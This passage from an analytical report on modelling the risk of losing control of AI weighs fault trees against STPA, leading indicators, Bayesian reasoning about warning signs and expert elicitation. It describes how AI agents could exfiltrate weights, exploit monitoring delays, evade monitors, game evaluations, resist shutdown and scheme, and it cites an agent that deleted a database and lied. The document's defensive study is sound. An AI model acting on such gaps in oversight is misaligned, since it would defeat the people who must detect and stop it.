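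Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of the inputs were too uncertain. They were also unsure about some of the gates, which they labelled "AND/OR?", because researchers disagreed on whether one good safety measure would be enough to make an AI's goals safe or several had to work together. Suppose there are four measures, each with an independent 50% chance of failing. If any one of them is enough, safety fails only when all four do, which has a probability of about 6%. If all four are necessary, the probability of failure is about 94%. In this example, knowing which gate is right matters more than refining the 50% estimates.

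AND and OR gates are easy to confuse, even in prose. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they restate this as requiring *both* that the AI becomes superintelligent and that people fail to contain it. The second version makes more sense, and it gives a lower probability. A second person can catch such slips with little effort by turning each gate back into a sentence.

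In SaferAI's review, Touzet and colleagues treat the 2017 tree as a foundation that still needs to be quantified. They define risk modelling as building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and harm, and they found that most work on AI does only one of these. Most published attempts at quantification measure what models can do, which they regard as an input to a risk estimate and not a substitute for one. Existing risk estimates tend to ignore dependence between events.

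#### A probability of 12.8%

A study posted online in June 2026 took the step that Barrett and Baum had avoided. It uses a bowtie diagram, in which a fault tree on the left leads to the top event and an event tree on the right branches from it into possible consequences. The researchers estimated a 12.8% probability of losing control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%.

The analysis covers six threats, including deceptive AI and subverted off-switches, and assigns two or three preventive barriers to each, 17 in all. It multiplies the probability of each threat by the chance that all its barriers fail, then adds up the six results. To allow for uncertainty, it repeats the calculation 1,000 times with inputs drawn at random from a range around each estimate. A single calculation using the central estimates, which can be done by hand, gives almost the same answer, 12.4%.

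The range is narrow because the study assumes its 23 inputs are independent. When they are drawn separately, some come out high and others low, and the errors largely cancel. But if the researchers were too optimistic about one barrier, they were probably too optimistic about others, especially as "scalable alignment techniques" protects against three of the six threats and is counted as a separate barrier each time. Setting every input to the low end of its range gives about 4%, and setting every input to the high end gives about 30%. Those are extremes, but a realistic range would be much closer to that width than to three percentage points.

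The ranges are also doubtful. The researchers give a source for each input in an appendix, but acknowledge there that they inferred the figures for 11 of the 17 preventive barriers, with no direct quotation to support them. For instance, they put the chance that a sandbox fails to contain an AI at 60%, based largely on informal games in which a person pretending to be an AI talked another person into letting it out "on many - but not all - occasions". Such games have little bearing on whether a network filter would stop an agent from moving its weights.

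Another figure seems to have changed its meaning. One row of the appendix quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as about 65% confident that advanced, agentic AI systems would be feasible before 2070. Two rows about off-switches also cite him for 65%, but as the rate at which power-seeking AI resists shutdown.

The researchers report that their result agrees with expert surveys, but this is weak confirmation because they used the same surveys to set the inputs. They also report a low expected severity, 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, supposedly for cases where control has already been lost, and conclude that mitigation mostly works. However, their formula multiplies the severity by the 12.8% probability of losing control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six consequences.

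The study openly relies on subjective estimates and assumes that barriers are independent, but its list of barriers could help someone building a tree. The 12.8% figure doesn't help decide where to put an alarm. About a fifth of it comes from people weaponising an AI that works as intended, which is misuse and falls outside loss of control as Bollinger and colleagues define it.

#### Better estimates

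Touzet and colleagues sum up the weakness of simulations like this one as "garbage in, garbage out". They propose questioning experts more systematically, for example with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's reasons before revising their estimates. They also describe how Murray (2025) tied such judgements to test results. Murray showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve and asked how likely attackers would be to complete a given step with help from a model of that ability. A developer could estimate B1 similarly by showing data centre operators the hardest purchasing task that its agent has completed.

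Even experts tend to be overconfident. Slovic and colleagues cite an experiment in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the right answer, and none of the ranges did. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study was "certain that the error bands are understated", although it still considered the methods the best available. For loss of control, an analyst should calculate T with high and low inputs and check whether the ranking of events changes. In the example tree, A1 keeps a larger factor than C as long as the weights are less likely to leave than the shutdown is to fail, so the choice of where to put the alarm doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

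### Branches that nobody drew

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* acknowledges that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic. Omitting a branch is harder to fix than giving it the wrong probability, because an omitted branch has no estimate to revise and no alarm.

The example tree has such a gap, because an agent could also pay for servers with stolen money, which neither B1 nor B2 covers. If the chance of that is 0.2, B rises from 0.44 to 0.55 and T rises by a quarter. In about a fifth of the cases where the agent can find computing power, stolen money would be its only way to get it, and alarms on the other two sources would miss those cases.

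People are bad at noticing when a fault tree is missing branches. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had seven branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, mischief and "all other problems". They asked people to divide 100 failures among the branches. Some participants saw the full tree, while others saw one with three branches removed. All were told that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

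If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the failures from the deleted branches into "all other problems". They moved only some of them:

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
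| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The comparison groups, 93 students and 13 mechanics, saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. A tree with missing branches can therefore make the top event seem less likely, as well as misdirect attention within the tree.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the gaps as laypeople. The mechanics did somewhat better than that suggests, moving about 40% of what they should have into "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same pruned tree, though the groups were small. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust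 enough. Mechanics have seen thousands of cars that wouldn't start, so the comparison is worrying for AI, where nobody has seen a full loss of control.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the bias: the missing causes don't come to mind, people aren't sure what belongs in which category, or they trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. If the missing causes don't come to mind, asking people to list their own before they see the tree should help. Clearer labels would reduce confusion about categories. Misplaced trust is harder to fix, and a neat diagram from a respected laboratory may well increase it.

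A common remedy is to give every OR gate an "other" branch, as Barrett and Baum did for types of AI they hadn't thought of. This stops the analyst from claiming that the list is complete. But the car experiments also had an "other" branch, and people gave it too low a probability. The probability of this branch should come from someone who has not seen the rest of the tree or, better, from a record of how many past incidents followed a path that no earlier tree contained. Each new incident is then a reason to revise the tree.

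Another remedy is to have two teams independently build trees from the same scenario. The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 ways for weights to leave a network, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's items, so its 10 items are probably about half of the total, which would be about 20. The two teams listed 16 between them, leaving about four for the "other" branch. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many appear in a second catch.

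The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same things, which is likely if they trained in the same field. Including an accountant or a data-centre manager on one of the teams would help. Slovic and colleagues also list kinds of causes that experts often overlook, including operators' mistakes and people's reactions to safety measures. For example, levees encourage people to build on flood plains, so floods become rarer but do more damage. Similarly, reviewers at an AI developer might read an agent's work less carefully because they know that an automatic monitor is also checking it.

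Some gaps will remain whatever the teams do, so at least one alarm should sit above an OR gate instead of below it. A check for large transfers out of the weight store would catch a path that nobody had listed under A, provided the transfer passed through the point being checked. This approach still assumes that an accident begins with something failing, and safety engineers have long objected that some accidents happen while every part works as designed.

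## Finding hazards when no part has failed

The software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the landing legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. As Leveson and Thomas (2018) recount in *STPA Handbook*, the software treated such a signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The false signals were expected, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements. No part was broken, so an engineer who looked only for broken parts would have missed the problem.

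Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when no part has failed. It treats safety as a problem of control, where accidents happen because the people and mechanisms meant to keep a system within safe limits don't do so. STPA is the main alternative to the fault tree for analyzing loss of control.

### Who controls what

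An STPA has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could, in bad conditions, lead to a loss. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, by which actions and with what feedback. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent, and can itself be controlled. For instance, a software engineer controls a coding agent by instructing it, and the agent controls the code by editing it.

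In the third step, the analysts consider how each control action could be unsafe. It could be missing, be the wrong thing to do, come too early or too late, or stop too soon or last too long. In the fourth step, they work out how each of these could happen, and they call the results loss scenarios. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that shares its title with a book by Leveson, gives a simple checklist for this step: a controller has to sense, understand, decide and act. An AI developer senses what its agents are doing mainly through logs.

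### A pause that comes too late

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer's safety team can pause a coding agent that works on the company's shared code. At 14:00 the agent finishes a change that gives its own account wider access to internal systems. Small changes need no human approval, so this one takes effect at 14:12, after passing automated tests. A monitoring program examines the session afterwards, and its alert reaches a reviewer at 14:30. The reviewer studies it for ten minutes and orders a pause, and the agent stops at 14:41.

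The monitor spotted the change, the reviewer judged it correctly and the pause worked. But it came 29 minutes after the change had taken effect. The order could also have been unsafe in other ways:

| Problem with the pause order | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | Two teams see the alert, and each expects the other to act |
| Wrong | The team pauses a harmless agent halfway through a database repair, leaving the database unusable |
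| Late | The agent stops at 14:41, but the change took effect at 14:12 |
| Stopped too soon | The team lets the agent resume before anyone has removed the wider access |

Carlucci and colleagues identify four general causes of a late order to stop an agent: a slow decision procedure, a delayed warning, a warning buried in routine data, and automated systems that have already acted on the agent's output. In the example, 30 of the 41 minutes passed before the alert reached anyone, so even an instant decision would have come 19 minutes late.

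Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by stating its opposite. Here, the developer must be able to detect and stop a harmful action before it takes effect. Carlucci and colleagues add a fallback for when oversight is too slow, in which the agent is slowed down or its output is held until oversight catches up. In the example, holding every change for 45 minutes would solve the problem without making anyone work faster, but it would also delay the harmless ones.

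### Three methods applied to one coding agent

The June 2026 study by Carlucci and colleagues is the most detailed application of this approach to loss of control. They had no inside access to an AI developer, so they modelled a generic one from published safety frameworks, risk reports, technical documentation and laws. They assumed this developer already had access controls, monitoring, human review and some restrictions on where agents could run, and looked for the risks that remained.

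Their first method, system-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), searches a plan of how a system should run for gaps and inconsistencies. Developers don't publish such a plan, so the researchers compiled one from the public documents. It yielded about 50 findings. Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires
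- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model's use when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Because no owner is named for pauses, a reviewer in the example who sees the alert at 14:30 may have to find out who can order one. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have assigned these jobs internally. They also report that the documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. This second finding is less secure, since their own table lists restricting deployment among the chief safety officer's powers.

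For the STPA, the researchers modelled three controllers: the safety team, the software engineer and the agent. A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a second instance of the model grouped them into about 30 general types (the published list has 35). Many types involve no broken component. For example, a reviewer may stop reacting to a warning that has often proved harmless. The researchers treat the list as a set of candidates because a language model's suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider.

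One of their eight hazards is an agent that acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene. The publicly reported 30-minute monitoring delay starts only when an interaction ends, and Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring sessions after they end. Agents can work for hours or a day at a time. If review starts only after the session, an action in the first minute of a six-hour session could go unreviewed for six and a half hours.

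The third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. It produced four patterns:

- **Drift:** Safeguards loosen together as exceptions accumulate, staff remove alarm rules that never catch anything, and the amount of code grows faster than the time to review it.
- **Model replacement:** A new model arrives overnight, but the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
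- **Saturation:** The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard by which people judge its work.
- **Anchoring:** Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code and tend to confirm it instead of judging the code independently.

Drift resembles the fire at Browns Ferry, where one cause disabled several safety systems, but drift could take months. FRAM normally relies on watching people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents, so they could not confirm that any of the patterns occurs. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to analysing an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

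### Causes around the control loop

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, the December 2025 study, looks more closely at a single loop in which people control a system containing an AI. It lists what could go wrong with the controller's decisions, the controller's understanding of the AI, the feedback, the means of intervening and the AI itself.

Several of the causes involve people who see the problem but can't or won't act. If the AI is much faster than they are, they have to predict what it will do instead of reacting, and their predictions are likely to be poor. They may know they should switch it off but refuse because the organisation depends on it. Or they may relax the safety rules after a quiet period, taking the lack of accidents as proof that the rules were unnecessary.

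In the study's worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag bomb threats. Supervisors check samples of both flagged and unflagged messages. If they miscalculate the error rate, they may leave a bad agent running, or take it out of service and bring it back too soon. A useful indicator would therefore be the share of known threats that the agent misses.

The researchers studied only one simple kind of loop, during normal operation, and excluded interactions between AI agents. They did not compare STPA with other methods, so the catalogue provides useful prompts but no evidence that STPA finds more hazards than fault tree analysis would.

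### The case against fault trees

Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees for loss of control because they trace accidents to failures of individual parts rather than to interactions between parts, and because they assume a clear trigger, which a gradual loss of control may lack. Carlucci and colleagues also rejected assigning a probability to each step, because there are no base rates.

Leveson and Thomas explain that parts can be safely analysed separately only if they operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and are not subject to feedback loops. A coding agent and its reviewers don't meet these conditions. When the agent does well, the reviewers relax and give it more freedom, which changes both what it can do and how likely they are to catch a mistake.

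The lack of base rates makes it hard to put numbers in a fault tree, but a tree without numbers still shows which combinations of events to block. Its events also don't have to be failures of parts, so a tree can include "the pause arrives after the change has taken effect". Leveson and Thomas themselves describe a fault tree built for TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, as the most complete that Leveson had seen in 35 years. It covered human and software behaviour in detail, and its builders included events they couldn't quantify.

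Thinking of such events in the first place is harder, and STPA's standard list of unsafe actions helps with this. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that traditional methods found, and many others, at a lower cost. However, they developed the method, and the comparisons they cite include presentations at MIT's own workshops on it. There is some outside evidence on how much work STPA takes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and knowing about these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

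STPA also depends on the analyst's judgement. Carlucci and colleagues concede that others working from the same documents would probably draw a different control structure, and a controller missing from the diagram is as easy to overlook as a missing branch in a tree. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that an AI system can act on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it, for example by influencing regulators or sabotaging research on oversight. Such actions may make the diagram wrong.

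Fault trees remain the better choice for scenarios with definite steps. Carlucci and colleagues accept that step-by-step models have been useful for analysing the criminal use of AI in cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data. An AI model that copies itself to outside servers also has to complete definite steps. The objection about triggers holds for the gradual loss of control in a hospital's scheduling, and STPA or FRAM is a better starting point there.

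The methods also lead to different indicators. A fault tree for copied weights leads to an alarm on large transfers, which may mean an attempt is under way. An STPA of the same developer leads to a measurement of how long it takes to stop an agent. A slow response shows that an attempt would be hard to stop, though it isn't evidence of one, and the developer can find this out months in advance.

### Assumptions as warning signs

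*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) derives such measurements from the assumptions on which a system's safety depends. It recommends listing these assumptions and monitoring whether each still holds, an idea adapted from planning methods that RAND developed for the US Army. Collecting more data is not enough. NASA was gathering 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle programme before it lost Columbia, and none helped to predict the accident.

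The assumptions are of three general types:

- The designers' original models were correct.
- People build, run and maintain the system as the designers expected.
- Later changes in the system or its surroundings have not invalidated the design.

The designers of TCAS, for instance, assumed that there would never be more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles during its first decades of use. Aviation authorities can count aircraft, so they can check this assumption long before a collision. The designers also assumed that airlines would train pilots to follow the device if it contradicted air traffic control, and that two controllers would be on duty on the ground. Both of these assumptions had been false for some time when two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, and either could have served as a warning.

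Every indicator should come with the assumption behind it, a way and a time to check that assumption, and an action to take if the assumption no longer holds. Leveson recommends choosing the action beforehand, because people tend to explain away unwelcome warnings. After the loss of Columbia, NASA set up an independent authority to approve safety decisions. If approvals took too long, engineers might start to bypass the authority, so Leveson suggests using approval time as an indicator.

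Leveson decides which assumptions to monitor by considering whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely it is to fail. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Boeing's 787 airliner was supposed to have one battery failure in 10 million flight hours, but it had two in the first 52,000.

The drawback is that almost any assumption could fail, so the list of risks can become long. An analysis of NASA's new authority produced 250. Leveson replies that design measures could deal with most of them and that the severity of the hazard can help rank the rest. In a trial at a drinking-water plant, an extension of STPA identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant, and managers adopted 14. The adoption suggests that managers found the list useful, but it doesn't show that the signs would have preceded an accident.

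### Three indicators for the coding agent

Applying Leveson's method to the coding agent might give the following indicators. They draw on measurements that Carlucci and colleagues recommend, but the exact definitions and actions are illustrative.

| Assumption | Indicator and unit | Check | Action if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can stop a harmful change before it takes effect | Time until the change takes effect minus time until a pause stops the agent (minutes) | Unannounced weekly drill with a harmless change | Hold the agent's changes for longer |
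| Reviewers have enough time to judge the agent's work | Agent-written changes per hour of reviewers' time | Daily count from review records | Limit the agent's output or add reviewers |
| The agent has only the access it needs | Combined age of all open permission exceptions (days) | Weekly count from access records | Remove exceptions that nobody can justify |

In the example, the first indicator is 12 − 41 = −29 minutes, so the assumption is false. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring the time from alert to intervention, but this could hide the problem. The response took only 11 minutes from when the alert reached the reviewer, which looks fast enough for a change that takes 12 minutes to go live. The measurement should start when the agent acts. The developer should look at the slowest responses as well as the average, since a single late pause can be enough to cause harm.

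The second indicator can worsen without anyone changing a rule. If reviewers spend five hours a day on 20 changes, each change gets 15 minutes on average. If the agent's output triples and the reviewers' time stays the same, the average falls to five minutes. Enough time doesn't guarantee a careful review, so Carlucci and colleagues would also check the quality of a sample of reviews.

For the third, ten exceptions that have each been open for 30 days total 300 days. The count should run from the date someone first granted access; otherwise staff could reset it by closing an exception and opening an identical one. An attacker could use detailed figures to find where the safeguards are weak, so Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing only aggregate or redacted indicators and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

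## Turning events in the tree into indicators

A developer can use a drill or an access review to check whether a safeguard still works, but not whether an agent is currently trying to take the weights. To detect that, the developer has to go through each basic event in the fault tree and work out what they would observe if it happened.

### A form for each event

Event A1 in the example tree is that the agent sends the weights out through its own account. No log has an entry for that, so the analyst has to pick something that a log does record and settle in advance how much of it counts. A form helps because an empty field is easy to notice. For a hypothetical developer whose model takes up one terabyte, it might read:

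| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | An agent's account sends more than 50 gigabytes from the weight store within 24 hours to addresses that are not on the approved list |
| Data source | Network log, matched with the weight store's access log |
| Unit | Gigabytes per account per 24 hours |
| Who can see it | The developer's security team, and an auditor if the developer allows it |
| Lead time | About two hours |
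| Innocent explanations | A backup to a new site, a mistyped destination, a move to another data centre |
| Coverage grade | Recorded but not examined |

At one gigabit per second, a terabyte of weights takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes to leave, and the running total passes 50 gigabytes after about 7 minutes. That gives a lead time of just over two hours to stop the transfer. The developer might still shut down the copies later, but a cautious estimate counts only the time before the weights are gone. This lead time also assumes that a program checks the log continuously. If a person reads it once a day, the weights will usually have left before anyone looks.

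"Innocent" here means only that the scenario is not under way, so theft by an employee would count as innocent too.

The coverage grade has four possible values:

- **Measured and examined now:** a person or program checks the record soon enough to act on it.
- **Recorded but not examined:** the log contains the transfers, but nobody looks until something has gone wrong.
- **Measurable but not measured:** the developer could time how long reviewers spend on each change, but doesn't.
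- **No known measure:** nobody can reliably find out whether a model that behaves well in tests would do the same if it were sure that nobody was watching.

A grade describes how well one organisation monitors an indicator on a given date. It does not measure how informative the indicator would be.

The observation is usually the hardest field to fill in. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) turns experts' worries into questions with definite answers. One expert feared a "warning shot" in which AI locked many people out of control of their own lives in some administrative domain. The paper replaces this with five alternative events, any of which would count. One is that AI systems stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. For comparison, the paper notes that felony convictions already prevent about 2.5% of the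 US voting-age population from voting, which is about half the threshold.

The same researchers tried to imagine cases in which each question would give the wrong answer. An analyst can test an indicator the same way, by describing one case in which the observation occurs although nothing is wrong and another in which the event happens without the observation. If either case is easy to imagine, the indicator's wording needs more work.

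### Dividing a dangerous ability into smaller ones

Some events in a tree depend on a model's capabilities, and waiting until a model has the full capability leaves no lead time. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes looking for "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that the dangerous one requires. In their analogy, a thief robbing a vault must be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools and good hand-eye coordination, and before that must be able to hold the tools.

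They arrange these skills in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In simplified form, the zones are:

1. The model can reason about itself and about the fact that others can affect it.
2. It can reason about the oversight it is under, and about having goals that differ from other people's.
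3. It can reason that discovery would make its goals harder to achieve, so it needs to evade or weaken oversight.
4. It can pursue goals covertly, and lie about its abilities or its goals.
5. It can do this under strong oversight.
6. It can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

Pistillo and Stix distinguish these zones from the capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies, which are levels of ability that need not be causally connected. The zones' causal order helps testers decide what to test next. If a model has reached the third zone, for instance, they can concentrate on whether it can hide its abilities.

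The order is also the weak point, because each step assumes that the later skill is impossible without the earlier one. That is plausible for a thief's manual skills but less certain for AI models, which often have an uneven mix of skills. A model might, for example, learn to hide its abilities because training rewarded hiding them, without ever reasoning about oversight. Pistillo and Stix present the zones as an illustration and recommend working out a fuller network of causes.

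Most of the zones still need an observation. For example, "Can reason about oversight" could be measured by the share of 200 test questions that a model answers correctly about its own monitoring. The last zone can't be measured this way, because a model that games evaluations without being noticed would pass the test for it. Its coverage grade is therefore "no known measure", and developers have to rely on the earlier zones.

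Pistillo and Stix also recommend that developers tell a government AI safety institute about a precursory capability as soon as an internal evaluation finds it, before release. In the practice they reviewed, outsiders usually learned of such results on release or later. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published the document describing its risks on 8 August, 86 days later.

### Seven indicators against the form

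Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators for loss of control, which are the best-known list. The form shows how far each indicator is from something a developer could monitor.

| Indicator | Signs that the list names | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Gaps or inconsistencies in the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts), and invented justifications | A way to tell an invented justification from a poor one |
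| Manipulation | None | An observation |
| Deception | Different answers in tests and in real use, or misleading answers to different kinds of user | Matched questions and a count |
| Self-preservation | None | An observation |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Anomalous calls to other software, unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests, attempts to take data out | A definition of "unusual" |
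| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that only looked right in training) | Worse performance in new settings, and goals reached by harmful or unintended means | A list of settings and a threshold |
| Model and behaviour drift | Unlogged changes to the model, retraining, unexpected changes in its parameters | A schedule of checks |

Of the seven, only unauthorised resource acquisition and drift are events that a log or file comparison could show directly. Scheming, deception and goal misgeneralisation have signs, but someone has to judge each case. Manipulation and self-preservation are classes of behaviour. None of the seven has a unit, threshold or lead time.

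Self-preservation is fairly easy to make measurable, because its description includes a model returning to old behaviour after a safety update. A developer could run the same 500 test tasks before the update, just after it and a month later, and count how many of the old faults have come back. For manipulation, the developer could count the messages in which an agent asks one member of staff for access that another has already refused. That would miss subtler manipulation, but two people reading the same messages would probably get similar counts.

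### How much an observation tells

A completed form still leaves open how much the observation should change anyone's mind. Suppose an analyst believes that there is a 1% chance that an agent will try to copy its weights out this month. The indicator appears in 60% of months with a real attempt and in 5% of months without one. Its likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attempt once the indicator has appeared:

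P(attempt, if seen) = (0.01 × 0.60) ÷ (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.006 ÷ 0.0555 ≈ 11%

If the month passes without it, the calculation uses the 40% of attempts that the indicator misses and the 95% of ordinary months in which it stays quiet:

P(attempt, if not seen) = (0.01 × 0.40) ÷ (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.004 ÷ 0.9445 ≈ 0.4%

Seeing the indicator raises the probability of an attempt about elevenfold, but an innocent explanation is still much more likely. Its absence is only mildly reassuring, because four in ten attempts would not trigger it.

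The formula also shows that reducing innocent sightings would help more here than catching every attempt. If the indicator caught every attempt, the ratio would rise to 20 and the probability after a sighting to 17%. If the developer instead reduced innocent sightings from 5% of months to 1%, the ratio would rise to 60 and the probability to 38%. The list of innocent explanations is therefore one of the most valuable fields on the form, because each explanation that somebody can rule out quickly makes the indicator stronger.

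Precursory capabilities, by contrast, are most useful as negative indicators. Suppose every model that could copy itself out can install software on a new server, but so can 80% of the models that couldn't. The ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so finding the skill is very weak evidence that a model can copy itself out. A model that truly lacks the skill, however, can't copy itself out. But a failed test may only mean that the testers did not draw the skill out.

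#### Two signs with one cause

An analyst can multiply the ratios of independent indicators. Two such indicators, each with a ratio of 12, raise the odds of an attempt from 1:99 to 144:99, a probability of about 59%. Multiplying would be wrong if the first indicator were the large transfer and the second were a jump in the bill for outgoing data, because any large transfer raises the bill, whether it is theft or a backup. The bill would add no evidence, and the probability would still be 11%.

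Most pairs lie between these extremes. The analyst should ask how much more probable the second sign is in a real attempt than in an innocent month, *given that the first has already appeared*. If the second sign then appears in 90% of real attempts and 60% of innocent months, its ratio is only 1.5, and the two signs together give about a 15% probability of a real attempt.

This mistake is easy to make with the list of seven indicators because its categories overlap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues place the coding agent that deleted a database on Replit, along with a similar case of lying in a test, under deception, self-preservation and scheming. An analyst who treated those as three separate warnings would count the same lie three times. This could inflate the warning level, because one of their criteria for the second-highest level is three or more indicators in a single case.

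### Asking experts what would change their minds

For most loss-of-control indicators, figures such as the 60% have to come from judgement. McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether structured interviews could at least find the events that would change informed people's estimates. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with an exceptional record in short-term forecasting.

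The interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100. They then named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially shift this estimate, typically one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers wrote 75 questions from the answers, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each one. The eight superforecasters and 11 experts also took a longer survey of 13 questions, including two from public forecasting sites, though each expert answered only a few.

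Respondents estimated the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if that event happened. People find this difficult, and many of the forecasters were inconsistent at first. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens, has to give extinction at least a 4% chance overall. The survey software asked people to revise answers that broke this rule.

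#### Scoring the questions

The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which is how far the answer should be expected to move a person's estimate. For an event c, it is

V = P(c) × D(c) + P(not c) × D(not c)

where D measures the size of the move. If an answer changes the estimate from p to q, then

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

An event that would change everything but almost never happens gets a low score, and so does a likely event that would change little. The researchers then divided V by the score for learning directly whether extinction will occur, which is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The result is the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer should remove. The indicator with a ratio of 12 would score about 20% on this scale for the question of whether an attempt is under way. The leading questions about extinction scored much lower with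 superforecasters:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
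| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible at low cost | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Investment in AI is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No highly capable AI exists that experts consider aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The ranking is fragile. One superforecaster gave the event in the second row a 0.5% chance but, if it happened, would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25%, and without it the average would drop from 3.6% to about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The power-seeking question held up best among superforecasters when the researchers resampled the answers.

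The interviews produced better questions than the most popular ones on forecasting sites. For events up to 2030, the new questions were nine times as informative on average. This is a fairly weak comparison, because nobody had written the popular questions to be informative about extinction. Colleagues who knew the experts well were poor at predicting which questions the experts would find informative. The experts ranked a question about AI buying goods on its own second among those for 2030, although it had been picked at random from the half that the colleagues and superforecasters ranked lowest. The people who will act on an indicator should therefore help choose it.

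An event can score high and still give poor warning, because the formula doesn't account for lead time. For example, the superforecasters' top question would be answered only after a million people had died.

#### Four events together

Seven of the superforecasters later considered every combination of four events: mass deaths, people shut out by AI, cheap pathogens and power-seeking. In their earlier judgments of each event on its own, the events would have multiplied their estimate of extinction risk by an average of 23.2, 13.4, 1.9 and 2.4 respectively. The product of these factors is about 1,400, which would turn a 1% risk into an impossible 1,400%. When asked about all four events together, they multiplied their estimate by only 10.7, from 0.94% to about 10%.

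Part of this gap comes from two outlying answers and a different way of averaging, so it does not measure how closely the events are connected. But it shows why an analyst needs to ask about combinations directly rather than multiply factors that people gave one at a time.

### When near-term signs move opinion little

The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together people who disagreed about AI risk to look for near-term events that would bring their views closer. Rosenberg and Karger (2025) later described this adversarial collaboration in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven domain experts who were concerned about the risk. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

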